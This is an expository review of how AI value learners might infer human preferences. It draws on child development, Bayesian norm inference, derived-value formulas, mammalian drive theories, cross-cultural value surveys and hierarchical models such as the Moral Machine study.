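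Lucas and colleagues explain the change by how many choices children have observed, so their account doesn't require younger children to reason badly. Assuming that everyone has the same tastes is simpler than assuming that each person has their own, and it predicts a small number of observations well if a child's family mostly likes the same things. With more observations, small but consistent differences between people add up until the simpler hypothesis fails. In their simulations, the learner switched from offering crackers to offering broccoli as it saw more choices. The simple prior spares younger children a lot of learning about most people, but it leads them to offer crackers to an adult who wants broccoli.

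### Where do moral rules come from?

A child can't see that an action is wrong the way they can see which toy Squirrel takes. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, discusses David Hume's remark that there is "no smell of evil". A boy who pushes his sister sees her fall and hears his father shout. He can't tell from the scene whether the push was wrong because he meant it, because she cried or because it happened indoors. Yet people grow up able to judge endless new cases and distinguish intended harm from harm that was a side effect.

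The legal scholar John Mikhail is the best-known defender of the view that children could not learn to make moral judgements from evidence alone. His argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, follows one that the linguist Noam Chomsky made about language. It holds that children's moral judgements depend on distinctions nobody teaches them, and that the examples they encounter are too few and too ambiguous to single out those distinctions from the many others that would fit. Mikhail concludes that the mind must contain an innate structure, which he calls a moral grammar, that rules out most of the alternatives.

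Nichols and colleagues (2016) offer a different explanation for one such distinction. People tend to learn moral rules about acts ("don't do this") rather than outcomes ("don't let this happen"). Their account draws on models in which people learn rules by ordinary Bayesian inference, as *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes.

A made-up example shows how a few cases could be enough. A child visiting Ana is told off three times, for shouting, slamming a door and dropping a pan near the sleeping cat. The rule might be "don't wake the cat" or "make sure the cat stays asleep". The second rule would also forbid leaving the window open when a lorry is coming, or failing to stop the dog from barking. Suppose there are 4 ways to break the first rule and 12 ways to break the second, and each telling-off is a random example of something the true rule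 forbids. The probability of the three examples is then (1/4)³ under the first rule and (1/12)³ under the second. The examples fit both rules, but they favour the first by 27 to 1. If the second rule were true, the child would probably also have been told off for failing to prevent a noise, such as by leaving the window open.

Adults can also infer norms from very few observations. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* tested this with 200 Americans and two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and an onlooker either says nothing or asks the diner to return it. People thought the restaurant was less likely to have a norm of returning trays when the diner left one behind, but more likely to have one if the onlooker then objected. Models in which both a shared norm and the individual's own desires could cause an action best predicted people's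 judgments. Because a norm applies to everyone present, an observer can learn about it by combining evidence from several people, which isn't possible for one diner's private wishes.

This experiment doesn't refute the poverty argument, because the researchers told the participants which norm to consider, and many of them were already sure it existed before they saw anyone act. The calculation about Ana's cat has the same gap, since it only compares two rules supplied at the start. A supporter of statistical learning has to explain where a child gets the candidate rules, and why she would treat what adults complain about as a random sample of what they forbid. Lattimore and Hutter's result applies to children too, so they need some prior. Researchers still disagree about whether that prior is specifically moral, or whether a general preference for simple rules and an ability to recognise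 intentions would be enough.

Mikhail's side has to specify what the moral grammar contains. Kleiman-Weiner complains that psychologists' theories about such capacities are often too imprecise to make testable predictions. The innate structure also has to allow large differences between societies. In some societies people regard giving a job to a relative as corruption, while in others they regard hiring a stranger instead of your brother as monstrous. A constraint loose enough to allow both views may not greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs.

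Kleiman-Weiner's proposal lies between the two. It holds that the mind fills the gap with its models of other people's intentions, beliefs and desires, and that children then learn from those around them how much weight to give different people's interests. This seems the most plausible of the three, since infants appear to reason about goals and effort well before anyone could teach them moral rules. But the infant studies don't show that this reasoning is innate, because ten-month-olds could have learned it by watching people.

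The dispute affects what someone building a machine has to give it before it starts learning. If statistical learning is enough, a machine with the same candidate rules could learn morality from the examples a child gets. If Mikhail is right, those examples won't be enough, and somebody has to supply the missing structure.

### Inferring one value from another

All these inferences start from something a person did or said, but people also confidently judge others' values without such evidence. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, he attributes this confidence to the relations between values. Nearly everyone wants to stay healthy and unhurt, and scorpions threaten that, so nearly everyone wants to avoid them.

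He proposes this as a solution to the value generalization problem. Inverse planning explains an action by the value it serves, and he extends the same reasoning to explain a value by a more basic value that it serves. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

The first term, r(o), is the intrinsic value of o, which is how much the person cares about it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x:

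Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x if o) + V(not x) × P(not x if o)] − [V(x) × P(x if not o) + V(not x) × P(not x if not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own, and they describe what she thinks o would cause.

His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 0.05 with the vaccine and 0.20 without it. If she gets nothing from the vaccine for its own sake, its value to her is

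V(vaccine) = (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = −0.5 + 2 = 1.5

If she were already immune, the vaccine would make no difference to her chances and its value would be 0.

A learner can also use one choice to infer what someone values, then use that to predict how much they would value another option. Suppose the time and discomfort of the appointment are worth −1 point to Miriam, and she goes. If she chose without error, the vaccine must be worth at least 1 point to her, so flu must be worth −6.7 or less (1 ÷ 0.15). Suppose she also believes that wearing a mask would lower her risk from 0.20 to 0.10. The learner can then work out that, without the vaccine, a mask would be worth at least 0.67 points to her, even if it has never seen her decide whether to wear one.

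With this kind of prior, a learner could infer how Ana feels about the scorpion from how much she minds pain. If 1,000 values all derived from 10 basic ones and the learner knew what Ana believed about their causes, it would need 40 bits instead of 4,000, again with 16 levels for each weight.

The formula can count the same benefit twice when one outcome leads to another. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it raises her chance of missing a week's work by 50 percentage points, and missing the week is worth −20 to her. Flu then gets a value of −10, as before. But if we also apply the formula to *not* having flu, we get +10, because avoiding flu makes her less likely to miss work. The vaccine is then worth 3 points instead of 1.5. Setting the value of not having flu to 0 corrects this. The list of outcomes also has to leave out the missed week if the value of flu already includes it.

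### What the formula needs to know

The formula derives some values from others, so a learner has to know the basic ones first. The learner also has to know what the person believes, which is often unclear from their behaviour. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam's neighbour too, but he thinks the vaccine lowers his risk only from 0.20 to 0.18. The vaccine is then worth 0.2 points to him, so he doesn't get it. A learner that assumes he shares Miriam's beliefs will conclude that he values avoiding flu at less than 6.7 points, and will then underestimate how much he values everything else that protects him from it.

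Even a learner that correctly infers a person's beliefs has to decide what to do about the false ones. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who smokes because he thinks it barely affects his health. Suppose smoking gives him 2 points of enjoyment, a serious disease would cost him 100, and he thinks smoking raises his risk of it by 0.001. By his own probabilities, smoking is worth 1.9 points. If it actually raises the risk by 0.1, smoking is worth −8 by the same basic values. The learner needs the first number to predict what he will do, but the second is closer to what he would want if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two valuations a machine should serve.

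New technologies are harder still, because the formula uses the person's own probabilities and she may have none for something she has never heard of. A learner would then have to predict both what she cares about and what she would come to believe about the technology if she encountered it. Her beliefs are easy to predict for a scorpion or an asteroid, where everyone agrees on the harm, but much harder to predict for an invention whose effects experts dispute.

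The formula also gives almost no information about r(o), the part of a value that isn't a means to anything else. Hume observed that if you keep asking a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy, then that sickness is painful, and then he will run out of reasons. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring among the things people value. Some of these may derive from other values, but a football fan may just want Liverpool to score. If so, the learner can't predict this from his other values and has to learn it from him or infer it from what it knows about football fans.

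De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, but his argument supports a weaker claim, that many values are predictable from others. He cites a large body of neuroscience research on how the brain computes expected values, which suggests that people derive some of their values this way. The research doesn't show how many basic values remain besides the derived ones, and that number determines how much less an observer has to learn.

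### Does a utility function hide the reason?

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked these relations by representing values with utility functions. A utility function in the economist's sense only records how much someone prefers one outcome to another. It can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and that she values being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps keep her free of flu. If a new strain made the vaccine useless, Miriam would stop wanting it, but a machine with only a list of her past utilities couldn't predict that.

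De Font-Reaulx is right about a bare list of utilities, but his criticism of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is too strong. He argues that IRL recovers a person's overall preferences rather than the rewards that produced them, so a learner watching Miriam would naturally conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. But the methods that began with Ng and Russell combine a reward function with a model of what each action leads to. The learner can assign −10 to flu and 0 to the vaccine, and planning with those rewards will give the vaccine its 1.5 points. De Font-Reaulx accepts that model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans using an explicit model of the world, has the basic tools to represent these relations.

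Models of human observers already use such tools. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) studied how people attribute goals and beliefs to an agent solving a puzzle with doors, keys and hidden objects. An observer who understands the puzzle infers from the agent's interest in a key that the agent wants something behind a door, not that it likes keys.

A learner that can represent the right explanation may still not choose it. A reward of 1.5 for being vaccinated, with no penalty for flu, explains Miriam's appointment just as well. The doorway reward in Ana's house had the same fault, because it made going out good in itself. To separate the two explanations, the learner could find out whether Miriam would still want the vaccine if she were immune. Otherwise it needs a prior on which outcomes people value for their own sake, and few people value vaccination that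 way.

The learner also has to plan with Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine rather than the true probabilities, just as the food-truck model uses the student's beliefs about the parking spots. Its features must also include flu. A learner that records vaccinations but not illnesses can only conclude that Miriam likes being vaccinated, however many appointments it sees.

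## What regularities in human values could a learner assume?

The learner's list of features could come from existing research. Neuroscientists have proposed short lists of human drives based on the brains of other animals. Psychologists have compiled other lists by asking people in many countries what matters to them.

### A starting point from other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016) argue in *Mammalian Value Systems* that a machine with a more accurate prior might learn from fewer examples and do less harm while learning. They imagine a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but does not know that the family loves it.

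Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. A machine would start with the mammalian part and refine it, for instance by analysing books, films and news. They suspect that many conflicts between cultures are shallower than they look. For example, if one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, they may really want spice and noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit them both.

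For the mammalian part, they use seven brain systems described by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven.

| System | What it drives | How it tends to feel |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, looking for food or shelter | Good or bad, depending on the occasion |
| RAGE | Attacking a particular threat | Bad, though winning can feel good |
| FEAR | Freezing, then fleeing or fighting | Bad |
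| LUST | Courtship and reproduction | Bad if frustrated |
| CARE | Looking after offspring and loved ones | Good |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation, seeking company | Bad |
| PLAY | Mock fighting, making friends, practising skills | Good |

A learner could take from this table a short list of features and, for most of them, the sign of the weight. Knowing the sign rules out half of the weight's possible values, which saves about one bit per feature.

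Sarma and Hay don't provide a working prior, since they assign no probabilities and test nothing. In Ana's case, CARE might explain why she walks around the sleeping cat, and SEEKING might explain why she goes to look at the picture. But the list doesn't make one explanation ten times as probable as the other, as the informed prior did. That would require data on how often people go out of their way for animals and for pictures, which can't be learned from studying rats. Sarma and Hay suggest that once machines can infer goals from video, researchers could check the idea by comparing the goals the machines infer from clips of people with those they infer from clips of other mammals.

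### Do the seven systems exist?

Panksepp's most direct evidence comes from experiments that stimulate animals' brains with electrodes. He claimed that stimulating corresponding regions deep in the brain reliably produces the same emotional behaviour in all mammals. In 2006, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reviewed studies of human experience, faces, bodies and brains, and disputed the underlying idea that anger, sadness and fear are natural categories with their own circuits. Panksepp (2007) replied that the causal evidence had not been adequately considered, and that basic emotion theory "easily survives" her critique.

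Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Men*, answered him in the same issue of the journal. They raise different doubts about different systems:

- PLAY has no well-established circuit, and the behaviours under RAGE are too varied to form a single category.
- PANIC, SEEKING and FEAR do have identifiable circuits, but the behaviour these produce may not be emotional.
- CARE and LUST have specific circuits too, but it isn't clear that each produces a distinct feeling.

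Barrett and colleagues also found the stimulation experiments much less consistent than Panksepp suggests. They quote the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein, who reported that electrodes in apparently the same place often evoke different behaviour in different animals, and that electrodes in very different places may evoke the same behaviour in one animal. In people, stimulation sometimes produced pleasant or unpleasant feelings, but they think any more specific claim goes beyond the data.

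LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, accepts that people inherited circuits that detect threats and trigger defensive behaviour, but denies that these are fear circuits. On his account, information about a threat goes to the amygdala, which controls the behaviour and the body's response, and separately to the cortex, which helps create the feeling of fear. He cites experiments in which people who saw threats too briefly to notice them reacted physically but reported no fear. Some patients with a damaged amygdala can still have emotional experiences.

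Other researchers have defended the idea of basic emotions or proposed alternatives. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that LeDoux's view conflicts with decades of Panksepp's findings about circuits that all mammals share. Scarantino (2018) keeps the basic emotions by defining them as states that motivate behaviour, with or without a feeling, and sees significant similarities between these states and LeDoux's survival circuits. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the short list of basic emotions and classifies emotions by what the reward or punishment is, how it comes about and what the person can do about it.

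A value learner can ignore some of this dispute. People try to avoid being hurt whether or not rats feel fear, so a prior with a negative weight on danger is reasonable whichever theory is right. But LeDoux's distinction matters for interpreting behaviour. If Ana screams on a roller coaster and then queues for another ride, the scream may come from a defensive circuit and be weak evidence of what she wants. A learner that treated every defensive reaction as evidence of her values would keep her away from roller coasters.

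Barrett's objection to RAGE is more damaging, because a single weight for several unrelated behaviours will predict all of them badly. If Rolls is right, there could be about as many features as things people find rewarding, and most of the saving would disappear.

### The proposal to replicate the evidence first

Sarma and Hay left these controversies for later papers. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron acknowledge Barrett's doubts and note that researchers in several fields had recently failed to reproduce a large share of published results. They propose that researchers identify the "linchpin" findings about human values, those that would most increase confidence in a whole body of work if they held up. Researchers would then repeat the studies behind these findings before anyone builds on them. Experts would nominate studies on a shared website and debate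 which to repeat.

A year later, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, still called this effort the most immediate next step. They had set up a project that was collecting suggestions for studies. They had also changed the middle part of the three-part division from human cognition to a set of human reward systems, such as those behind storytelling and gift giving. Such an early change suggests that the division is a rough guide rather than a finding.

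The idea reached a wider audience in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), a long survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer. They summarise the mammalian proposal favourably and recommend studying drives that many species share, but they report no replications from the project and no test of the prior. They add that machines shouldn't copy human drives exactly, since some lead to aggression and the pursuit of power.

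Replication could settle only part of the disagreement. Panksepp and Barrett both accept that stimulating certain parts of the brain can change behaviour, and mostly disagree about how consistent the changes are and what they mean. Repeating the experiments could measure the consistency, but would not show whether an animal that attacks is angry. Sarma and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they also want experts to identify the controversies most worth resolving.

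A more modest way to form a prior is to use a questionnaire. According to *Nature nurtures our wellbeing*, the Affective Neuroscience Personality Scales measure how people differ on six of the seven systems. The scales omit LUST, partly because questions about sex might distort answers to the other questions. With enough answers, a learner could estimate how much people vary on each system and which systems are correlated, but it would have to assume that the answers reflect those brain systems.

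### Innate drives and a learning brain

Steven Byrnes also traces values to old parts of the brain, but he thinks those parts shape an adult's values through a lifetime of learning. As Mineault and colleagues describe his account, the genes specify the drives in a "steering subsystem", which includes much of the hypothalamus. A "learning subsystem", which includes the neocortex, learns from scratch, using the rewards and other signals that the steering subsystem sends it. Byrnes estimates that roughly 96% of the brain learns this way.

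He wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind people's social and moral intuitions, edit those drives, and build them into machines. That would give a machine motives of its own, whereas a prior helps it guess Ana's. Understanding innate drives would be useful for both, but knowing someone's drives would still leave much unknown about what she values as an adult.

A young songbird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. As the bird sings, its dopamine neurons become more active when the song goes better than expected and less active when it goes worse. A learner that knew only the bird's innate drive could predict that the bird will want to match some tutor's song, but it would also have to know which tutor the bird heard to predict which song. Similarly, people may come to find money rewarding because it buys food.

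Mineault and colleagues list further difficulties. People have many drives at once, and some rewards shrink as a person gets more of them. Water, for example, is worth a lot to someone thirsty but little after they drink. Rewards also change with age and social setting. Researchers understand the rewards for food fairly well but know much less about those for affection, recognition and parental care, which a machine looking after a person would most need to understand.

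Recording the brain does not remove the ambiguity either. Researchers commonly train artificial networks on different tasks and check which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. In one study that Mineault and colleagues cite, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of people listening to English podcasts equally well. The recordings therefore couldn't show which objective, if either, the brain was pursuing.

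They also suggest working backwards from dopamine signals, which seem to report how far an outcome differs from what the brain expected. In the standard model this prediction error is

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the state after − value of the state before

where the value of a state is the total reward the animal expects from there on. This has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the value of each state as its potential. Under Ana's garden reward, the kitchen is worth 9 points and the garden 10. Her prediction error is 0 when she goes out or stays out, and −0.9 when she stays in the kitchen or comes back in. A learner that mistook these signals for rewards would predict her behaviour perfectly, yet conclude that she gets nothing from being in the garden. To recover her 1 point a minute, it would need separate evidence of how good each state is. Mineault and colleagues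 add that real dopamine signals are mixed and depend on the animal's internal state.

### Values as concepts that carry a feeling

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, tries to describe what this learning produces. He distinguishes a reward, which someone gets now, from the value of a situation, which is the reward she can expect from it in future. He proposes that the brain stores its estimates of value partly as good or bad feelings attached to concepts. On this account, a human value is a concept that covers situations in which the person received rewards before, and that she now values for its own sake.

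His evidence comes from several fields. DeepMind's Atari-playing agent learned similar representations for game screens with similar expected rewards, even when the screens looked different. Rats normally dislike intensely salty food, but when they are short of salt, they want it even before tasting it in that state. Someone attacked in a street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there.

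If Sotala is right, a learner should expect concepts with the same source of reward to carry similar feelings. It could then assume correlations between weights, and would have a way to judge new situations. His example is American landowners, who traditionally owned everything above their land, without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public. Landowners' preferences until then would suggest that they should be able to forbid flights. A machine that had learned why people value owning land could have worked out that they would lose little by giving up the upper air.

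The proposal complicates the idea that a learner can derive most values from a few basic ones. Sotala thinks that some concepts, but not all, keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. De Font-Reaulx's formula gives Miriam's vaccine no value once she is immune, but on Sotala's account she might have come to value being vaccinated for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues warned against machines that mistake means for ends, but if Miriam has turned this means into an end, a learner that treated it only as a means would be wrong about her. Sotala doesn't say how to predict which means will become ends, and he admits that the framework is not specific enough to yield new predictions.

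### What people in many countries say they value

Surveys measure the values adults report without explaining where those values come from. In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the best-known system, in which people everywhere recognise ten basic values. He arranged them in a circle: universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to you), conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, and self-direction, which is next to universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides conflict, as benevolence does with achievement.

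Schwartz first tested this on samples from 20 countries, mostly teachers and students, and researchers have since tested it in more than 80. The broad circle has held up well, as has an average ranking with benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power near the bottom. The boundaries between neighbouring values are less consistent. When Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz analysed a short version of the questionnaire in 20 European countries in 2008, they could distinguish only seven values, because neighbours such as power and achievement merged. An earlier questionnaire had also worked poorly in parts of Africa and Asia, so Schwartz and colleagues wrote a more concrete one.

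This gives a learner a list of ten features, typical sizes for their weights, and correlations between them. The correlations depend partly on how the ratings are scored. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating before comparing values. The ten scores then add up to zero for everyone, and if they vary equally, the average correlation between two values must be −1/9. A slightly negative correlation may therefore come from the scoring rather than from a conflict between the values.

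Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, traces moral judgements to intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sotala explains that the theory derives the care foundation from an adaptation for looking after one's own children. The main questionnaire drew on more than 34,000 visitors to a research website, who were not a random sample of humanity. In American samples, liberals emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more equal weight to all five foundations. The theory therefore offers a learner a list of moral features and some correlations, including one with politics.

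The five-part structure fitted people's answers poorly when Iurino and Saucier tested it in 27 countries in 2020. In 2023 Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and it performed better across 19 populations. A learner using the old list would have missed the difference between someone who thinks everyone should get the same and someone who thinks people should get what they earn.

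Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. In 2019 they studied ethnographers' writing on 60 societies and found 962 passages containing a moral judgement of one of these behaviours. All but one of the judgements were favourable. The exception was from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. In 2024 Curry and two colleagues used automated text analysis to study another 196 societies and again found most of the seven in most societies.

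This is the best available evidence for the signs in a prior, though it covers only what ethnographers chose to record, and their not mentioning a behaviour isn't evidence either way. It gives almost no information about the sizes of the weights. Two societies can both approve of helping relatives and of fairness but disagree about which matters more, so one may condemn giving a job to a relative while the other condemns giving it to a stranger. A learner that knew only the signs could not predict either verdict.

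### Learning one value from its neighbour

Suppose a machine has learned how much Ana cares about the people close to her and wants to estimate how much she cares about everyone else. Let benevolence and universalism both average 4 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. I.e. people who are 1 point above average on benevolence are typically half a point above average on universalism. These numbers are illustrative. If scores follow the usual bell curve and the standard deviations are equal, Bayes' rule gives

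new estimate = average universalism + correlation × (her benevolence − average benevolence)

Ana scores 5.5 on benevolence, so the machine raises its estimate of her universalism from 4 to 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.75. The standard deviation of that estimate falls only from 1 to √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. Her score also helps the machine estimate values across the circle. If benevolence had a correlation of −0.4 with power, the machine would lower its estimate of how much she values power by 0.6 points.

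Another way to judge the saving is to count the direct measurements of universalism that would reduce the uncertainty by the same amount, assuming each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation | Rise in the universalism estimate | Remaining standard deviation | Equivalent direct measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.3 |
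| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 4.3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, Ana's exact benevolence score would give the machine a third as much information about her universalism as one measurement of universalism would. In practice, the machine would have only a rough estimate of her benevolence. From a single benevolence measurement of 5.5 with the same random error, it would estimate her benevolence at 4.75 and her universalism at 4.38. Moderate correlations therefore only slightly reduce the number of measurements needed for any one value, although the reductions add up when a learner has evidence about several related values. Very high correlations reduce the number further, but two values that correlate that strongly are almost the same value, as Davidov and colleagues found with power and achievement.

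The machine would still have to work out how to act on a score. Universalism includes concern for nature, so a score of 4.75 makes it somewhat more likely that Ana minds waking the cat, but no survey measures how many extra steps each point of universalism would justify to avoid waking it.

### Is there a short list at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has long argued that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program or list of principles would capture them. He reasons that natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, but organisms can't calculate what will do this, so people evolved many separate desires that used to help. Sotala draws on the same idea in discussing simulations by Singh and colleagues, in which the best rewards for an agent included rewards for play that only became useful later in life.

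In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky adds that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. A machine with a full account of what people enjoy but none of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats Panksepp's seven systems or Schwartz's ten values as a complete list, because a learner can't assign a weight to boredom, however much evidence it has, if boredom isn't among its features.

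The complexity of values counts more against using a short prior than against using a prior at all. If Byrnes is right that the innate drives would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, then 3,000 lines at 100 bits each would come to 300,000 bits, far too much to learn from Ana's comparisons. But she shares most of that information with everyone else, so it has to be worked out only once, and the machine can then ask her about the differences. Yudkowsky and Panksepp both explain values by evolution but arrive at very different numbers of drives, which suggests that evolutionary reasoning alone can't settle how many there are.

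The surveys also can't show that a list of human values is complete, though they can show that the items on it are widespread. Schwartz chose his questions to cover the values he expected, and Curry and colleagues searched for the seven behaviours that their theory predicts.

### Are values weights on a single scale?

Every prior described so far would feed into a reward function that is a weighted sum. Sotala gives several reasons to doubt that one fixed set of weights can describe a person. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, so someone can crave what she no longer enjoys. In one experiment, many three-year-olds pointed at the tray with more treats even though they knew they would get the other one. A learner that took their choices at face value would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

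More detailed models can handle some of these cases. If water is worth more to a thirsty person, the learner can make the weight on water depend on thirst. It can also treat the children's pointing as a failure of self-control and attribute it to the planner.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the values and reasons behind people's preferences need not share a common scale, and adding features doesn't answer this objection. Suppose Ana has offers to work as a nurse and as a gardener, and can't say that either is better. The gardening offer is then improved by a pay rise that would be worth 1 point to her in any other choice. If she had valued the jobs exactly equally, and β = 1, she should now choose gardening with probability 0.73. But she is still just as undecided. A learner that uses a single scale has to conclude that the pay rise is worth nothing to her here, or that she isn't thinking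 clearly.

A learner could represent Ana better with a range of weights. Suppose the nursing job does 2 more units of good for others and the gardening job brings 4 more points of enjoyment. If Ana's weight on a unit of good ranges from 1 to 3 points, nursing is between 2 points worse and 2 points better than gardening. After a rise worth 1 point in the gardening job, nursing is between 3 points worse and 1 point better, so she still has no settled preference. A rise worth more than 2 points would make gardening better under every weight in the range.

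A learner that allows for this has to estimate both ends of a range for each such weight instead of one number, so it has more to learn and gains more from a good prior. Schwartz's questionnaire can't supply that prior, because it records one rating per value and not how far someone would let it vary. It would be better to ask people which choices leave them torn and how large an improvement would settle the matter. Until a machine has such evidence about Ana, it should leave the choice of job to her.

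## Can the prior be learned from other people and other tasks?

The numbers in the informed prior about Ana were only an illustration. A learner could estimate real ones by watching her housemates. If most of them walk round the sleeping cat and nobody goes out of their way to see the picture, the learner has good reason to expect the same of Ana.

This only works if some of the housemates cross the house while the cat is elsewhere. Otherwise their walks are as ambiguous as hers.

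### Learning about a group and its members together

A hierarchical Bayesian model simultaneously estimates what is typical of a group and what each member is like. It uses the members' behaviour to estimate the group's average and how much people vary around it. These two estimates then serve as the prior for each member, including someone new.

Suppose the housemates' penalties for waking the cat average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1. A few walks by Ana give the learner a rough reading of her own penalty, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2. If both follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

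estimate for Ana = group average + s × (her reading − group average)

s = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance of the error)

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Here s is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, so a reading of 6 raises the estimate only from 4 to 4.4. Knowing the group is worth as much as four readings of Ana herself. If the housemates differed more, with a standard deviation of 3, s would be 0.69 and the estimate would be 5.4. Knowing the group would then be worth less than half a reading. Other people's data saves the most examples where people are most alike.

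Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use a model of this kind to explain how children could learn whose interests count, and for how much. In their model, a person's utility includes other people's welfare as well as her own:

utility = w(self) × own welfare + (1 − w(self)) × the sum over other people of (weight on that person × their welfare)

The weight on another person is the sum of the weights for whichever of five abstract principles apply: being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having a personal relationship of give and take, and belonging to the same wider cooperative community. The weight on oneself is a sixth weight. A separate term covers attachments that no principle explains.

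Suppose Ana's weights are 0.5 for herself, 0.3 for kin, 0.1 for her group, 0.05 for everyone and 0.05 for the two kinds of reciprocity together. Her brother belongs to her group, so her weight on him is at least 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. A stranger from another group gets 0.05. If a favour lowers her welfare by 1 unit and raises the other person's by 3, doing it for her brother changes her utility by −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 3, or about +0.18. Doing it for the stranger changes it by about −0.43. Given these weights, a learner can also predict how she would treat a cousin, even with no data on how she has treated that cousin before.

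The six principles reduce the number of weights to learn. In a society of 20 people, each person could value each of the other 19 differently, which would require 380 weights. With the principles, there are 120. The hierarchical model also links these weights by assuming that each person's weights vary around the average for her group, and it infers the averages and the individual weights together.

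Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored this in a simulation, without any data from children. They created 20 artificial agents in two groups and had a learner observe 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of their decisions. In each decision, an agent weighed its own welfare against another agent's, or weighed the welfare of two other agents against each other. Most of the decisions came from the learner's own relative and group, as they would for a child. The learner quickly inferred the weights of the agents closest to it but remained uncertain about the other group. It was also slow to infer which agents had personal reciprocal relationships, and made more mistakes about them.

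The simulation shows that the inference works if people choose this way, since the agents followed the same formulas that the learner assumed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the exact mathematical forms as provisional. Even 500 decisions averaged 25 per agent, so the samples were not tiny.

### Eight moral judgements per person

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to real people's choices on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Each session has 13 dilemmas, with characters drawn from 20 kinds, such as a girl, an old man, a doctor or a dog.

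Kim and colleagues translated the characters and circumstances into 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts towards both "female" and "doctor". A person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of these features, and her choices follow the noisy choice formula. Each person's weights vary around the group's average, and the model also learns which weights are correlated. Someone who cares a lot about saving infants probably also cares about saving pregnant women, so her judgement about infants helps the model estimate how much she cares about pregnant women.

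The researchers drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents. The model learned from each person's first 8 judgements and predicted the other 5. Eight two-way choices carry at most 8 bits, far too few to determine 18 weights, so most of the information about a person has to come from other sources. The researchers compared the full model with three simpler benchmarks.

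| Model | What the weights apply to | Whose weights they are |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Individual characters and circumstances | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, with no group |
| Full model | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, linked by the group |

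The difference between benchmarks 1 and 2 shows the gain from abstraction. Comparing the full model with benchmark 2 shows the gain from letting people have their own weights, and comparing it with benchmark 3 shows the gain from using information from the group. The full model improved steadily as the groups grew, but benchmark 3 did not, because nothing it learns about one person affects its estimate for another.

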